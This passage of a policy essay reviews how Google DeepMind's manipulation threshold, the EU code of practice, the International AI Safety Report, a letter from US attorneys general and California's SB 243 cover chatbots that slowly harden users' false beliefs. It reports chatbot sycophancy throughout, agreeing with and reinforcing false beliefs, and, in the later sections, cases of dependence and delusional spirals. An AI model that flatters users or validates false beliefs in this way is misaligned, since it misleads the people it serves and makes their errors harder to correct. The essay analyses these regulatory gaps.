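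Monitoring is a sensible way to look for something that develops over months, if the company tracks how individual users' beliefs change. But monitoring for influence operations would mean looking for coordinated accounts, and the bookseller has only one account. The framework's definition of severe harm also includes an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A million people who each become slightly harder to correct don't make up a single incident, even if their combined losses are larger.

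### Google's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the current version. A model reaches the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with people, and so add to severe harm. Like OpenAI, Google describes this part of its policy as exploratory.

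The wording could include slow reinforcement, because it covers beliefs as well as actions and allows for effects that take more than one conversation. Google also measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. On a generous reading, a chatbot that kept a false belief at 80, when the belief would otherwise have fallen to 60, counts as changing it by 20 points.

However, Google lists manipulation under misuse, which it defines as the risk that "threat actors" will use a model to cause harm. A default chatbot that agrees with someone at home involves no threat actor. Google also gives the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation as one reason not to recommend costlier security against the theft of models capable of it. That makes sense for theft, because society has more time to respond to a slow threat, but it is less reassuring for ordinary use, where slow harm is easier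 to overlook.

Google DeepMind (2026) mentions the threshold alongside the manipulation study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues. That study scored strengthened beliefs separately, so it could detect reinforcement that shows up on the scale within one session. To detect slow reinforcement, Google would need a much longer trial, like the one proposed earlier, that ends with a challenge to the belief.

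### The European code and the international report

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

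Of all the provisions in these documents, this second duty could most clearly cover gradual reinforcement. Sycophancy is a tendency, and a company could treat its effect on users' mental health or judgement as a risk to assess. But the company would have to identify that risk itself, and the experimental evidence is weak enough that it could conclude the risk is small.

The code also requires companies to report serious harm to a person's mental health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within 10 days. They must do so if they have good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm. This could apply to a delusional spiral if someone tells the company about it, but not to a belief that has simply become harder to correct.

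Companies are still working out how to apply the code. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the code met to discuss, among other things, how to identify scenarios in which manipulation could cause harm. The taskforce could include a scenario in which nobody intends to manipulate anyone.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of evidence led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses influence and manipulation as a form of malicious use, according to Inside Privacy. It sets no thresholds. Mugglehead reports that the report found only limited evidence of large-scale manipulation. That finding is about people using AI to sway the public, so it offers little reassurance about chatbots that agree with users unprompted.

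The report does cover the most severe possible results of agreement. Irish Examiner's *People more lonely and using AI chatbots as companions, says report* quotes it as saying that some users of AI companions have developed emotional dependence or delusions after long interactions, although investigations continue. But someone whose ordinary false belief has become firmer has neither a manipulator nor an obvious illness, so they fit neither of the report's categories.

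### Laws and warnings about agreement

State officials in the US have objected to validation more directly. In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states wrote to AI developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI chatbots may mirror users' delusions in conversations, shows study* (Singh, 2026) reports that they asked for stronger safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warned that companies could face legal action. Their complaint doesn't depend on anyone having used a chatbot to persuade or deceive. But a letter can't by itself create a legal duty, and a prosecutor would have to show that a chatbot's agreement with users broke an existing law and probably that it caused harm. Causation would be hard to prove from chat logs alone, for the same reasons as in the delusion cases.

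Lawmakers have mostly regulated companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to make clear that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. Operators must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break.

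These rules could help people in a crisis, and a reminder to stop might interrupt a very long conversation. But the rules don't limit how much a chatbot may agree with a false belief. The disclosure rule is also unlikely to prevent beliefs from hardening on its own. In the experiment on warning labels by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, a banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any outcome measured.

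A law that covers only AI companions may also miss much of the problem. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists sycophancy among the design features behind emotional and relational risks. It argues that policymakers shouldn't separate AI companions from general chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design. The argument applies at least as well to beliefs, since neither Brooks, who began with a question about pi, nor the bookseller, who wanted help with a letter to the council, started out looking for companionship.
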